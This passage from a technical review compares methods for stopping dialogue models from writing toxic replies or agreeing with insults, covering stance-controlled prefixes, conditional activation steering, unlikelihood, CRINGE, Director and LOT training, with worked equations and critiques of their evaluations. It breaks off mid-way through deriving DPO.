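These prefixes are the same for every input. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) combined a fixed prefix with others that depend on information about each input, and reported better results than plain prefix-tuning. But its tasks, such as summarisation, did not require the model to work out whether a message was offensive.

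### A classifier in front of the generator

As a baseline, Qian and Yan built a system in which RoBERTa, a classifier related to BERT, first labels the user's message. If RoBERTa predicts "offensive", the system gives DialoGPT a toxicity prefix and a non-supportive stance prefix. Otherwise, it gives DialoGPT only the toxicity prefix.

The classifier labelled 78.7% of the 300 test messages correctly, so it made about 64 mistakes. Its F1 was 0.709, and the published averages imply that roughly 110 of the messages were offensive. These figures suggest that the classifier missed about 32 offensive messages and wrongly flagged about 32 others, and the generator can't correct mistakes of either kind.

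### From the message to a stance prefix

Qian and Yan's own method has no separate classifier. DialoGPT computes a new stance prefix for each message, with the help of a trained *meta prefix*. There are two meta prefixes, $h_\alpha^0$ for acceptable stances and $h_\alpha^1$ for unacceptable ones. During training, the program chooses between them with the index

$$m_r = t_c\, s_r$$

which is 1 only in Case 4, where the reply supports an offensive message.

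The program places the chosen meta prefix before the user's message and runs the frozen DialoGPT. The output is the stance prefix, a block of numbers the same size as the other prefixes. The program then adds to it, number by number, the toxicity prefix that matches the reply's label $t_r$ (toxic or non-toxic). It places the sum after the message, and DialoGPT runs a second time to predict the reply.

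Real prefixes here have 10 positions with 49,152 numbers each. With only two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Message | Stance prefix | Toxicity prefix | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new bus timetable is a mess" | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.4, 0.0) |
| The insult to Milltown | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.3, −0.2) | (0.7, 0.4) |

The toxicity prefix shifts both rows equally, so the difference between them comes from the stance prefix. After training, the developer keeps $h_\alpha^0$ and the non-toxic prefix and discards the other two. The remaining prefixes hold about a million numbers, or 0.3% of DialoGPT's size. A live message needs no label, because the stance prefix that DialoGPT computes already includes any adjustment for the message's offensiveness.

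### Three losses

The language-modelling loss makes each training reply probable when DialoGPT receives the matching prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, c, t_r, m_r)$$

After the insult to Milltown, "That's unfair" is a training example for $h_\alpha^0$ and "Yeah, you're right" is one for $h_\alpha^1$. But Cases 1, 2 and 3 all use $h_\alpha^0$, so a meta prefix that produced almost the same stance prefix after every message might fit the data well enough. The other two terms therefore use the label $t_c$.

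The *stance contrastive loss* compares the two meta prefixes on the same offensive message. If $f(h, c)$ is the stance prefix that DialoGPT computes from meta prefix $h$ and message $c$, then

$$d_s = \lVert f(h_\alpha^{m_r}, c) - f(h_\alpha^{1-m_r}, c) \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_s = t_c \max(m - d_s,\, 0)^2$$

The distance $d_s$ is the straight-line distance, and the margin $m$ is 0.8. Multiplying by $t_c$ removes the term for harmless messages. This loss separates Case 3 from Case 4.

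The context contrastive loss holds the meta prefix fixed and compares messages. Let $\bar{e}_0$ be the average stance prefix that $h_\alpha^0$ yields after harmless messages, and $\bar{e}_1$ the average after offensive ones:

$$d_c = \lVert \bar{e}_0 - \bar{e}_1 \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \max(m - d_c,\, 0)^2$$

The context contrastive loss separates Case 3 from Cases 1 and 2. If the two stance prefixes in the table were the averages, their distance would be $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$ and the loss would be $(0.8 - 0.5)^2 = 0.09$, so training would move them apart. At a distance of 0.9, the loss is zero and the term has no further effect. A model that ignored the message completely would have a distance of zero and a loss of 0.64.

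The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{LM} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_s + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

The contrastive terms require only that the stance prefixes differ. If the two stance prefixes in the table were swapped, their distance would still be 0.5, so a chatbot that supported insults and objected to complaints could satisfy both terms perfectly. The language-modelling loss determines which stances follow which messages, using $h_\alpha^0$ to make objections probable after offensive messages and both agreement and disagreement probable after harmless ones.

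The required distance of 0.8 is also small. Spread evenly over the 491,520 numbers in a prefix, it changes each by about 0.001. The loss compares only averages, so training could meet the margin through any systematic difference between the two groups of messages, such as their length or the amount of swearing. The contrastive term therefore can't ensure that DialoGPT distinguishes individual insults from harmless remarks.

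### Measuring stance shift

Qian and Yan trained and tested the method on ToxiChat. For training, they used replies that DialoGPT and GPT-3 had written, with only the last comment in each thread as the context. An automatic classifier on the GATE Cloud service classified new replies as supporting, denying, commenting on or querying the message.

After offensive messages, a lower support score is better. After harmless messages, the aim is to leave the stance as it was, so Qian and Yan measured *stance shift*, the sum of the absolute differences from the uncontrolled DialoGPT over the four stances. Qian and Yan's detailed scores reproduce the reported value of 0.089:

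| Stance after harmless messages | DialoGPT | Full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.000 |
| Deny | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.009 |
| Comment | 0.350 | 0.305 | 0.045 |
| Query | 0.162 | 0.197 | 0.035 |
| Sum | | | 0.089 |

A three-way version merges comments and queries into one neutral class. The neutral scores are then 0.512 and 0.502, and the shift is 0.009 + 0.010 = 0.019. Most of the four-way shift therefore comes from the model asking more questions and making fewer comments.

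The paper's formula defines stance shift for a single reply, but the published values match differences between averages, so opposite changes can cancel out. For example, a chatbot that stopped agreeing with a hundred harmless messages and started agreeing with a hundred other harmless messages would have a stance shift of zero.

### Results against the baselines

Besides the classify-then-generate system, the baselines were a single prefix trained on acceptable replies and a pair of contrastive prefixes for acceptable and unacceptable replies. The last three rows leave out one or both contrastive losses:

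| Model | Four-way shift | Three-way shift | Support, harmless | Support, offensive | Self-toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | – | – | 0.262 | 0.253 | 0.156 | 110.43 |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.369 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 161.73 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.355 | 0.324 | 0.157 | 183.91 |
| Classify-then-generate | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.403 | 0.315 | 0.173 | 159.39 |
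| Full method | 0.089 | 0.019 | 0.262 | 0.225 | 0.157 | 156.85 |
| No stance loss | 0.132 | 0.042 | 0.241 | 0.219 | 0.149 | 156.33 |
| No context loss | 0.135 | 0.113 | 0.253 | 0.225 | 0.171 | 454.61 |
| Neither loss | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.221 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 430.91 |

All three baselines supported offensive messages more than uncontrolled DialoGPT did. The training data is one likely cause. Qian and Yan discarded neutral replies, because treating them as disagreement gave worse results, and balanced the rest by repeating examples. The models were therefore trained only on agreement and disagreement, although most replies in ToxiChat are neutral.

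Qian and Yan also found that the classify-then-generate system's toxicity prefix had become biased toward agreeing, with a support score of 0.403. This bias seems to have done more damage than the classifier's mistakes. If support was about 0.40 after the 32 or so insults the classifier missed, it must have been about 0.28 after those it caught, since the overall score was 0.315. That is still above DialoGPT's 0.253, so even a perfect classifier would not have brought support down to DialoGPT's level. The comparison is weak evidence against classifying first, because a classifier with a better toxicity prefix might have done well.

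Prefixes can have unintended effects in other tasks too. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) measured unintended bias in models that controlled sentiment. The bias score was 27.45 for GPT-2, 40.64 with an ordinary prefix and 39.89 with contrastive prefixes, so contrasting the wanted attribute with its opposite hardly reduced the bias.

Qian and Yan's full method starts from the same toxicity prefixes as the classify-then-generate system but trains them further, together with the meta prefixes. The stance prefix can then offset the tendency to agree, which may explain why support after harmless messages returned to exactly DialoGPT's level.

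### What the contrastive losses contribute

The full method reduced support for offensive messages by 11%, from 0.253 to 0.225. Without either contrastive loss, support fell further, to 0.200. The losses made the control more selective by limiting its effect on harmless messages, but they did not make the chatbot less supportive of insults.

Without the losses, support for harmless messages fell from 0.262 to 0.221 and denial rose from 0.226 to 0.295, so the chatbot objected more whatever the message. With both losses, denial of harmless messages was only 0.235, while denial of offensive ones rose from 0.261 to 0.292. The full method was still only modestly selective, supporting harmless messages at a rate of 0.262 and offensive ones at 0.225, a gap of 3.7 percentage points.

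Most of the benefit came from the context contrastive loss. Removing it alone increased the three-way stance shift from 0.019 to 0.113 and nearly tripled perplexity. Qian and Yan suggest that without this loss, training makes less use of the harmless messages. That explanation seems incomplete, because the language-modelling loss still includes those messages and plain prefix-tuning reached a perplexity of 162 with no contrastive loss. The poor fluency also complicates the comparison above, because garbled replies may account for some of the fall to 0.200.

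The case for the stance contrastive loss is weaker, although Qian and Yan call both terms critical. Removing it slightly reduced support for offensive messages (0.219) and self-toxicity (0.149) and left perplexity unchanged; only stance shift got worse. This is odd because the term applies only to offensive messages and is meant to separate acceptable from unacceptable replies to them.

The method also did not reduce self-toxicity, which was 0.156 for DialoGPT without the method and 0.157 with it. Self-toxicity fell from 0.139 to 0.132 after harmless messages but rose from 0.188 to 0.199 after offensive ones. The toxicity prefix had much less to remove than in the GPT-2 experiment, because DialoGPT's developers had already filtered its training data. Perplexity increased from 110 to 157. On these scores, the method slightly reduced support for insults but made replies noticeably less fluent.

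### How reliable the scores are

Each model gave ten replies to each test message, so its support score for offensive messages is based on about 1,100 replies. If the scores are shares of replies, the fall from 0.253 to 0.225 is about 30 replies. Two identical models would differ by that much roughly one time in eight. The increase from 0.200 to 0.225 could also be chance, so we can't conclude that the contrastive losses raise support.

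The evidence that the context loss protects harmless messages is stronger. Removing the loss increased denial of these messages from 0.235 to 0.283, or by about 90 replies out of 1,900, which is too many for chance variation in the sampled replies to explain. But Qian and Yan fixed the random seed at 42 and report one result per version, so it's unclear how much the outcome varies between training runs. The training set also held only 1,000 examples, including the repeated ones, so 30,000 steps with 16 examples each meant 480 passes through it. Without the neutral replies, it also contained no examples of ignoring an insult.

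The stance scorer is a further source of doubt. As its basis, Qian and Yan cite research on classifying reactions to rumours, a different task from recognising agreement with insults. By its scores, the uncontrolled DialoGPT supported offensive messages no more often than harmless ones (0.253 against 0.262), whereas ToxiChat's crowd workers had found it almost twice as likely to agree with offensive comments. Both results could be right, because in Qian and Yan's test the replies were new and DialoGPT saw only the last comment. But the scorer may be missing the pattern that the method is meant to correct, and Qian and Yan did not have people check its labels.

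Relying on one automatic scorer is risky in general. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) retested systems that control sentiment and topic, using the average of three classifiers instead of one. Five of the eight scores that could be compared were lower than the original papers had reported. DExperts' success rate at controlling sentiment fell from 95.4% to 50.5%. The correlation between old and new scores across all eight was only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz did not test toxicity or Qian and Yan's method.

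Qian and Yan also did not measure whether the replies fit the conversation, and their published examples are mixed. When a user crudely called someone stupid about economics, the contrastive prefixes produced "he's not wrong", while the full method produced "Like literally every economist says he's smart", which is relevant and opposes the insult. Two other replies from the full method make no sense, though their wording would not count as toxic. When a user asked what a woman had been wearing, it answered, "She was very cute and had the very best design of the UFC." A threat to kill people again drew a garbled offer to teach the user how to deal with such a situation.

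### Later ways of using the context

Later researchers have mostly used other methods to make control depend on the context. *CMD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains models to find the toxic parts of a prompt, replace them with harmless wording of similar meaning, and then continue the cleaned text. It also uses a contrastive loss, but on replies instead of contexts. CMD reduced the share of prompts for which GPT-2 XL wrote something toxic from 31.1% to 5.5%, and perplexity improved from 41 to 30.

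This works less naturally in conversation. A model might turn the insult to Milltown into "People from Milltown find the timetable hard to read" and answer, "Yeah, that's true." The user, who sees only the original insult and the answer, would think the model agreed with the insult. Cleaning the context inside the model can therefore hide why a supportive reply is offensive.

*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Qian and Yan's problem. Its method builds prefixes for each prompt without training. The model first writes several continuations and rates their toxicity itself. It then processes the prompt with the least toxic continuation in front, and again with the most toxic ones in front. The differences between the resulting activations give a toxic direction, which the method subtracts as the model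 writes its answer. For GPT-2 Large, this reduced the share of toxic prompts that received a toxic continuation from 85.8% to 51.9%, while perplexity rose from 13 to 23.

Yi and colleagues also tested contextual offence, using 526 prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their example is the answer "Yes, this is common sense" to a question about whether disabled people are a burden. The classifier Llama Guard scored each prompt and reply together, so it could in principle detect such agreement. They report lower toxicity on this test too, but Llama Guard rated an ordinary chat version of Llama as safer than their detoxified model. They attribute this result to implicit toxicity that Llama Guard missed.

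Newer methods steer activations directly, but only under certain conditions. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which compares the model's internal state with a "condition vector" and steers only if they match closely enough. The model then refuses a harmful request but answers normally when asked which countries use the euro. This again puts a classifier in front of a generator, but the classifier is a simple comparison inside the model.

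CAST's gate is either open or closed. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced it with one that can be partly open. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier on the activations of 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For each token, the classifier gives a probability $g$ that the activations $a$ resemble the toxic ones, and the model uses

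$$a' = (1 - g)\,a + g\,T(a)$$

where $T(a)$ is the fully steered version. With $g = 0.1$, a token gets a tenth of the steering.

One version of DSAS trains the gate and the steering together, and it ran into the same difficulty as Qian and Yan's language-modelling loss. With a loss only on toxic examples, the gate opened almost fully for every input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added a penalty for changing the activations of harmless control sentences:

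$$\mathcal{L}_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat{a}_i - a_i \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ are the average activations of control sentence $i$ without and with steering, and the full loss sums this penalty over the layers. The context contrastive loss requires the signals for harmless and offensive messages to differ, but both can change. This penalty instead discourages any change to the activations for harmless text, which is a more direct way to spare harmless messages.

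In a comparison that limited the loss of fluency and general knowledge, constant steering reduced the toxicity of Qwen 2.5 (7B) from 29.4% to 14.2%. Adding the separately trained DSAS gate reduced it to 9.8%, compared with 11.1% for CAST. For Gemma 2 (2B), toxicity was 18.5% without steering, 4.5% with constant steering, 3.5% with DSAS and 14.1% with CAST. A gate can lower toxicity further because it allows stronger steering where the text is toxic without damaging other text.

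Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, confirmed that it helps to choose when to steer a model, and added a way to choose which neurons to steer. GAPS changes a neuron only if its values reliably distinguish toxic from non-toxic examples and its current value is more like the toxic ones. On Gemma-3 (4B), under a fixed limit on lost capability, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together.

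The tests of DSAS and GAPS scored the toxicity of continuations, not agreement with insults. To control stance, a developer could steer the model away from example replies that agree with insults, and use replies that agree with harmless remarks as the control sentences that should stay unchanged.

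## Training against toxic replies: unlikelihood, CRINGE, LOT and preference losses

Steering methods use toxic examples to decide how to change a model's activations while it generates text. Developers can also train the model on such examples, so that it needs no correction later. The difficulty is deciding what should replace a bad reply, because lowering the probability of one reply always raises the probability of others.

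### What good replies don't teach

Training only on good replies also makes bad ones less likely, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. But it doesn't single out tokens known to be bad. At each position, a training step raises the logit of the token in the good reply and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose a good reply to the insult to Milltown starts with "That's", and the model gives "Idiots" and "Tuesday" a probability of 0.05 each. Training lowers both logits by the same amount, even though "Idiots" starts an insult and "Tuesday" would only be odd. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) identified this weakness in models that repeat themselves.

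Removing toxic replies from the data also removes information about the messages they answered. If the only reply to an insult was another insult, the cleaned dataset contains no reply to that message. *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model trained this way may generalise poorly to toxic messages. This may be one reason fine-tuning on safe replies did not remove most of DialoGPT's offensive replies.

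Another gap arises because the model is trained to continue text written by people, but in use it continues its own words. Errors can therefore build up, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. If a chatbot has begun a reply with "People from Milltown are", its training data may have contained no polite reply with that opening.

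### Unlikelihood: lowering a bad token's probability

An early attempt to train on bad replies lowered their log-probability directly. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid", and searched for messages that would make a chatbot likely to reply with them. A search succeeded if the chatbot gave every word of the sentence at least the average probability of words in real replies. They then lowered the sentence's log-probability after that message until it no longer met this threshold. Between these updates, they trained on ordinary exchanges to preserve the chatbot's other abilities.

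For a chatbot trained on technical support chats, the search succeeded for 16.4% of the sentences before this training and for none afterwards. The method also generalised to new wording, at least for direct insults. For 500 similar sentences that the training had not used, the rate fell from 12.6% to 2%. For a chatbot trained on film subtitles, the rate on unused sentences fell by a smaller proportion, from 36.6% to 12.2%, but adding 2,000 paraphrases to the training list lowered it to 6%.

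The method also made some common words improbable even in normal text, because training against "i hate you" lowers the probability of "i" and "you" as well as "hate". To prevent this, He and Glass skipped six common words and the end marker when applying the penalty. That works for direct insults but not for replies that are offensive only in context, such as "Yeah, you're right", which can consist entirely of common words.

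Unlikelihood training uses a gentler penalty. Welleck and colleagues developed it to stop models from repeating themselves. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended it to whole replies that people had labelled as bad. For a bad reply $r^-$ to a context $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-_t \mid c, r^-_{<t})\big)$$

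A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}$, where the first term is computed on the good replies and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. Li, Roller and colleagues applied this method to contradictions, not toxicity, but it needs only replies labeled good or bad.

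The same reply can be a good example after one message and a bad example after another, because each probability depends on the context. A developer could train for "Yeah, you're right" after the complaint about the timetable and against it after the insult to Milltown. The loss would then be lower for a model that distinguishes the two messages, provided that the labels account for context.

The unlikelihood formula doesn't specify a replacement for the bad token. A training step that lowers the logit of "Idiots" also raises the logits of all other tokens, and the most probable ones rise most. If the next most probable token is "Morons", unlikelihood makes that insult more likely. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the method can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

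### CRINGE: ranking a bad token below an alternative

Jiang and colleagues addressed this by comparing the unwanted token with the correct one and leaving the other logits alone. In GPT-2's greedy output, this reduced the share of repeated four-token sequences from 50.9% to 0.8%, while the better version of unlikelihood reduced it to 14.4%. But the method requires a correct token for each position, which a toxic reply lacks.

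Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, take the alternative from the model's own predictions. For each token of a bad reply, their method lists the model's five highest-ranked tokens other than the bad one and samples one of them in proportion to its probability. If $s^-$ is the logit of the bad token and $s^+$ that of the alternative, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+)}{\exp(s^+) + \exp(s^-)} = \log\big(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\big)$$

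Suppose "Idiots" has a logit of 3 and the alternative, "That's", has a logit of 1. The difference is 2, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^2) = 2.13$. If training lowers the logit of "Idiots" to −1 while the alternative stays at 1, the loss falls to $\log(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.13$. In practice, each step also raises the logit of "That's" by as much as it lowers that of "Idiots", so "That's" overtakes "Idiots" sooner.

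The losses also differ in how strongly they lower the logit of a token that is already unlikely. The table shows the gradient of each loss with respect to the bad token's logit, before any weighting. The CRINGE values use an alternative token with a probability of 0.05.

| Probability of the bad token | Minimising log-probability | Unlikelihood | CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
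| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Minimising the log-probability of a bad token, as He and Glass did, pushes hardest when that probability is already near zero, and it keeps pushing unless a stopping rule ends it. Unlikelihood has the opposite weakness, because it hardly pushes on a token with a probability of 0.05, although a chatbot that samples its words would still write that token one time in twenty. CRINGE pushes hard until the bad token ranks well below the alternative and then eases off.

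Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, left unlikelihood out of their dialogue experiment because it produced "generally meaningless responses". The responses may have been meaningless because their version, by their description, minimised the log-probability of the whole rejected reply, which has no lower limit, whereas Welleck and colleagues' loss can't fall below zero.

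CRINGE doesn't fully solve the problem of replacement either. Suppose the only alternatives are "That's" and "Morons", and "Morons" has a logit of 0. The method then samples "Morons" 27% of the time, and each time, training makes "Morons" more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can already supply reasonable alternatives, but a chatbot trained on Reddit may not be able to do so after a hostile message.

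Repeating the training can correct some of these mistakes. After the first round, the model writes new replies to the training messages, a classifier labels them as good or bad, and training continues with these replies added to the dataset. If the model has learned to replace "Idiots" with "Morons" in the first round, the classifier can label the new reply as bad for the second.

### CRINGE, Director and reranking compared

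To test the method, Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot that had learned only from Reddit, without the later polite conversations. The training data included good and bad examples from Wikipedia comments and from conversations collected for safety research. The chatbot then answered toxic comments from Wikipedia. One classifier and, separately, Perspective measured the share of safe replies:

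| Method | Safe (classifier) | Safe (Perspective) | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | – | 15.4 |
| PACER | 73.1% | – | 15.5 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | – | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| Sigmoid | 94.7% | 97.0% | 16.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

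Reranking generates several replies with beam search and picks the one a classifier rates best. It can't help if all the candidates are toxic, and beam search often yields close variants of one reply. FUDGE and PACER use a separate classifier to guide the choice of each token, much as GeDi uses a second language model. The sigmoid method gives each token its own yes-or-no probability, and these probabilities don't have to add up to one.

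Director puts the writer and the classifier in one network. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, added a second output layer, which estimates for every token in the vocabulary whether choosing it would keep the reply acceptable. The model then combines the two layers' outputs:

$$p_i \propto p_{\text{LM},i} \; p_{\text{good},i}^{\,\gamma}$$

Here $p_{\text{LM},i}$ is the ordinary probability of token $i$, $p_{\text{good},i}$ is the second layer's estimate and $\gamma$ sets the estimate's influence. With $\gamma = 1$, if "Idiots" has an ordinary probability of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.1, it scores 0.04. If "That's" has an ordinary probability of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.9, it scores 0.18 and becomes the more likely word.

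Director's two layers share the rest of the network, so it took only 0.32 seconds per reply in Arora and colleagues' test, compared with 0.23 for BlenderBot alone, 1.99 for FUDGE and 3.73 for PACER. Sharing also made the replies safer. When they froze the language model and trained only the new layer, the proportion of safe replies fell from 90.3% to 77.5%. CRINGE changes only the loss, so it needs no extra layer.

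CRINGE's 99.9% may be inflated because it comes from the same classifier that labelled the method's second round of training data. Perspective had no part in the training, and its scores confirm that repeating CRINGE makes replies safer. They don't show that it beats Director, which scored 100.0%, because both methods are too close to the maximum for Perspective to separate them.

Human judgements suggest that the classifier overestimates safety. Arora and colleagues had people rate replies to 150 toxic comments, and the raters judged 107 of Director's replies (71%) and 54 of BlenderBot's (36%) safe. On the full test set, the classifier had rated 90% and 61% safe. Director's improvement over BlenderBot was about as large by either measure. Adolphs and colleagues used the same classifier and report no human ratings of safety, so the true figure for CRINGE is probably below 99.9%.

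The F1 score in the last column of the CRINGE table measures how many words a chatbot's reply shares with a person's reply to the same message. The messages came from ConvAI2, a set of friendly conversations, so the scores show that training against toxicity didn't harm ordinary small talk, but not whether the replies to toxic comments made sense.

Adolphs and colleagues' published examples of those replies are mixed. After a comment that wished a group of people dead, BlenderBot wrote that it wanted to see them "go out with a bang", while CRINGE expressed sympathy and asked about hobbies. After an obscene comment, BlenderBot wrote that it had been about to say the same thing, which is a clear contextual offence, and Director also agreed. CRINGE gave a safe reply that abandoned the conversation, saying it was sorry that the user felt that way and adding, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

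CRINGE also improved chatbots that learned from users' ratings of ordinary replies, but a second round of it helped only on familiar topics, where word overlap rose from 17.5 to 18.0. On new topics, word overlap fell from 18.4 to 17.8. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that the model overfit, or adapted too closely to its training examples.

### LOT: moving between a safe and a toxic model

CRINGE compares a bad token with one alternative. LOT, short for "Learn nOT to", compares the model's whole distribution over the next token with those of two other models. Khalatbari and colleagues fine-tuned one on safe conversations and the other on toxic ones. During training, all three models receive the same context, and the loss pulls the chatbot towards the safe model and away from the toxic one:

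$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LOT}} = \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} - \gamma\, d_{JS}(p, p_{\text{tox}}) + \lambda\, d_{JS}(p, p_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $p$ is the chatbot's distribution, and $\xi$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Unlike DExperts, LOT needs its two helper models only during training, so generating replies takes no extra time or memory.

The distance $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$,

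$$d_{JS}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The average $m_i$ is at least half of $p_i$ and at least half of $q_i$, so neither ratio can exceed 2 and neither logarithm can exceed 1. The divergence therefore lies between 0, for identical distributions, and 1, for distributions that share no tokens.

This limit matters because LOT subtracts the distance from the toxic model, so training pushes that distance as high as possible. The more common Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$, has no upper limit. If the chatbot gives two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the toxic model gives the second word a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is 9.0. If the toxic model's probability for that word falls to one in a trillion, the KL divergence rises to 18.9, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence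 is 0.31 in both cases.

With KL, the model could keep lowering its loss by favouring words that the toxic model would almost never produce, whether or not they made sense. This reduction in loss could outweigh the term that keeps replies fluent. The Jensen-Shannon term can lower the loss by at most $\gamma$ per token.

In practice, Jensen-Shannon and KL performed similarly. The toxicity score was 0.610 with Jensen-Shannon and 0.656 with KL, while perplexity was slightly better with KL (7.13 against 7.31). LOT needs only a few passes through the data, so the KL term may not have time to grow too large.

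The test used BlenderBot-small and the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. Defender, one of the baselines, searches the message and the reply for words that may have caused toxic output, hides them and generates the reply again.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Different words per reply | Canned replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
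| BlenderBot | 3.130 | 14.77 | 23.3 | 10.17% |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 2.825 | 15.67 | 18.7 | 0.73% |
| Defender | 2.480 | 8.11 | 12.3 | 0.01% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 1.163 | 7.96 | 18.0 | 0.15% |
| LOT | 0.610 | 7.31 | 17.4 | 0% |

In their abstract, Khalatbari and colleagues state that LOT reduces toxicity "by up to four-fold". That fits the comparison with Defender ($2.480/0.610 \approx 4.1$), and the gain over the original BlenderBot is even larger, at 5.1. But fine-tuning on clean data is the cheaper alternative that a developer would try first, and against that baseline the gain is under twofold:

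$$\frac{1.163}{0.610} \approx 1.9$$

Khalatbari and colleagues also give no unit for the toxicity scores, and such ratios are meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, as a percentage does.

LOT did slightly worse than training on clean data when it used only one of its two distance terms. It scored 1.270 with only the push away from the toxic model and 1.229 with only the pull towards the safe one. One possible reason is that LOT trained on the whole dataset, in which 39% of the training utterances were offensive. If its maximum-likelihood term also covered those utterances, it would have taught the model toxic replies that the other terms then had to suppress.

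People who compared replies side by side judged LOT more than three times as safe as the model fine-tuned on all the data and almost twice as safe as Defender. They also found it about as relevant as Defender and more relevant than the fine-tuned model. Khalatbari and colleagues call these two models the best baselines, although the model trained on clean data had a much lower toxicity score. The human evaluation therefore left out the most important comparison, between LOT and the model trained on clean data.

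LOT's replies contained 25% fewer different words than BlenderBot's. Khalatbari and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the disappearance of the stock replies BlenderBot used to change the subject. Those replies can't explain much of it, because each would have needed about 76 different words to account for the whole drop. LOT may write shorter replies, or it may have lost some variety. Clean-data training had nearly the same effect, so most of the drop probably comes from fine-tuning on this dataset rather than from LOT's extra terms.

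Each test used a single message and a single reply, so the results don't show whether LOT would avoid endorsing an insult from earlier in a conversation or stay polite under repeated provocation. Khalatbari and colleagues had to adapt Defender, which was designed for conversations of several turns, and this may have put it at a disadvantage.

### DPO: comparing whole replies

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a preference alignment method that learns from pairs of replies, one chosen ($r^w$) and one rejected ($r^l$). The chosen reply only needs to be better than the rejected one. People often find it easier to compare two replies than to write a good one, and each pair includes a specific alternative to the rejected reply.

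DPO simplifies an older procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model $R(c, r)$ to predict people's choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring $r^w$ to $r^l$ is

$$\sigma\big(R(c, r^w) - R(c, r^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

so equal rewards give a probability of one half. They then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage. The penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

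Rafailov and colleagues started from a known solution to this problem. The best possible chatbot multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales:

$$p^*(r \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(c, r)}{\beta}\right)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(c)$ is a sum over all possible replies, which nobody can compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives

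$$R(c, r) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(r \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

and the last term is the same for every reply to a given message. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and preferences depend only on that difference. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the pairs directly:

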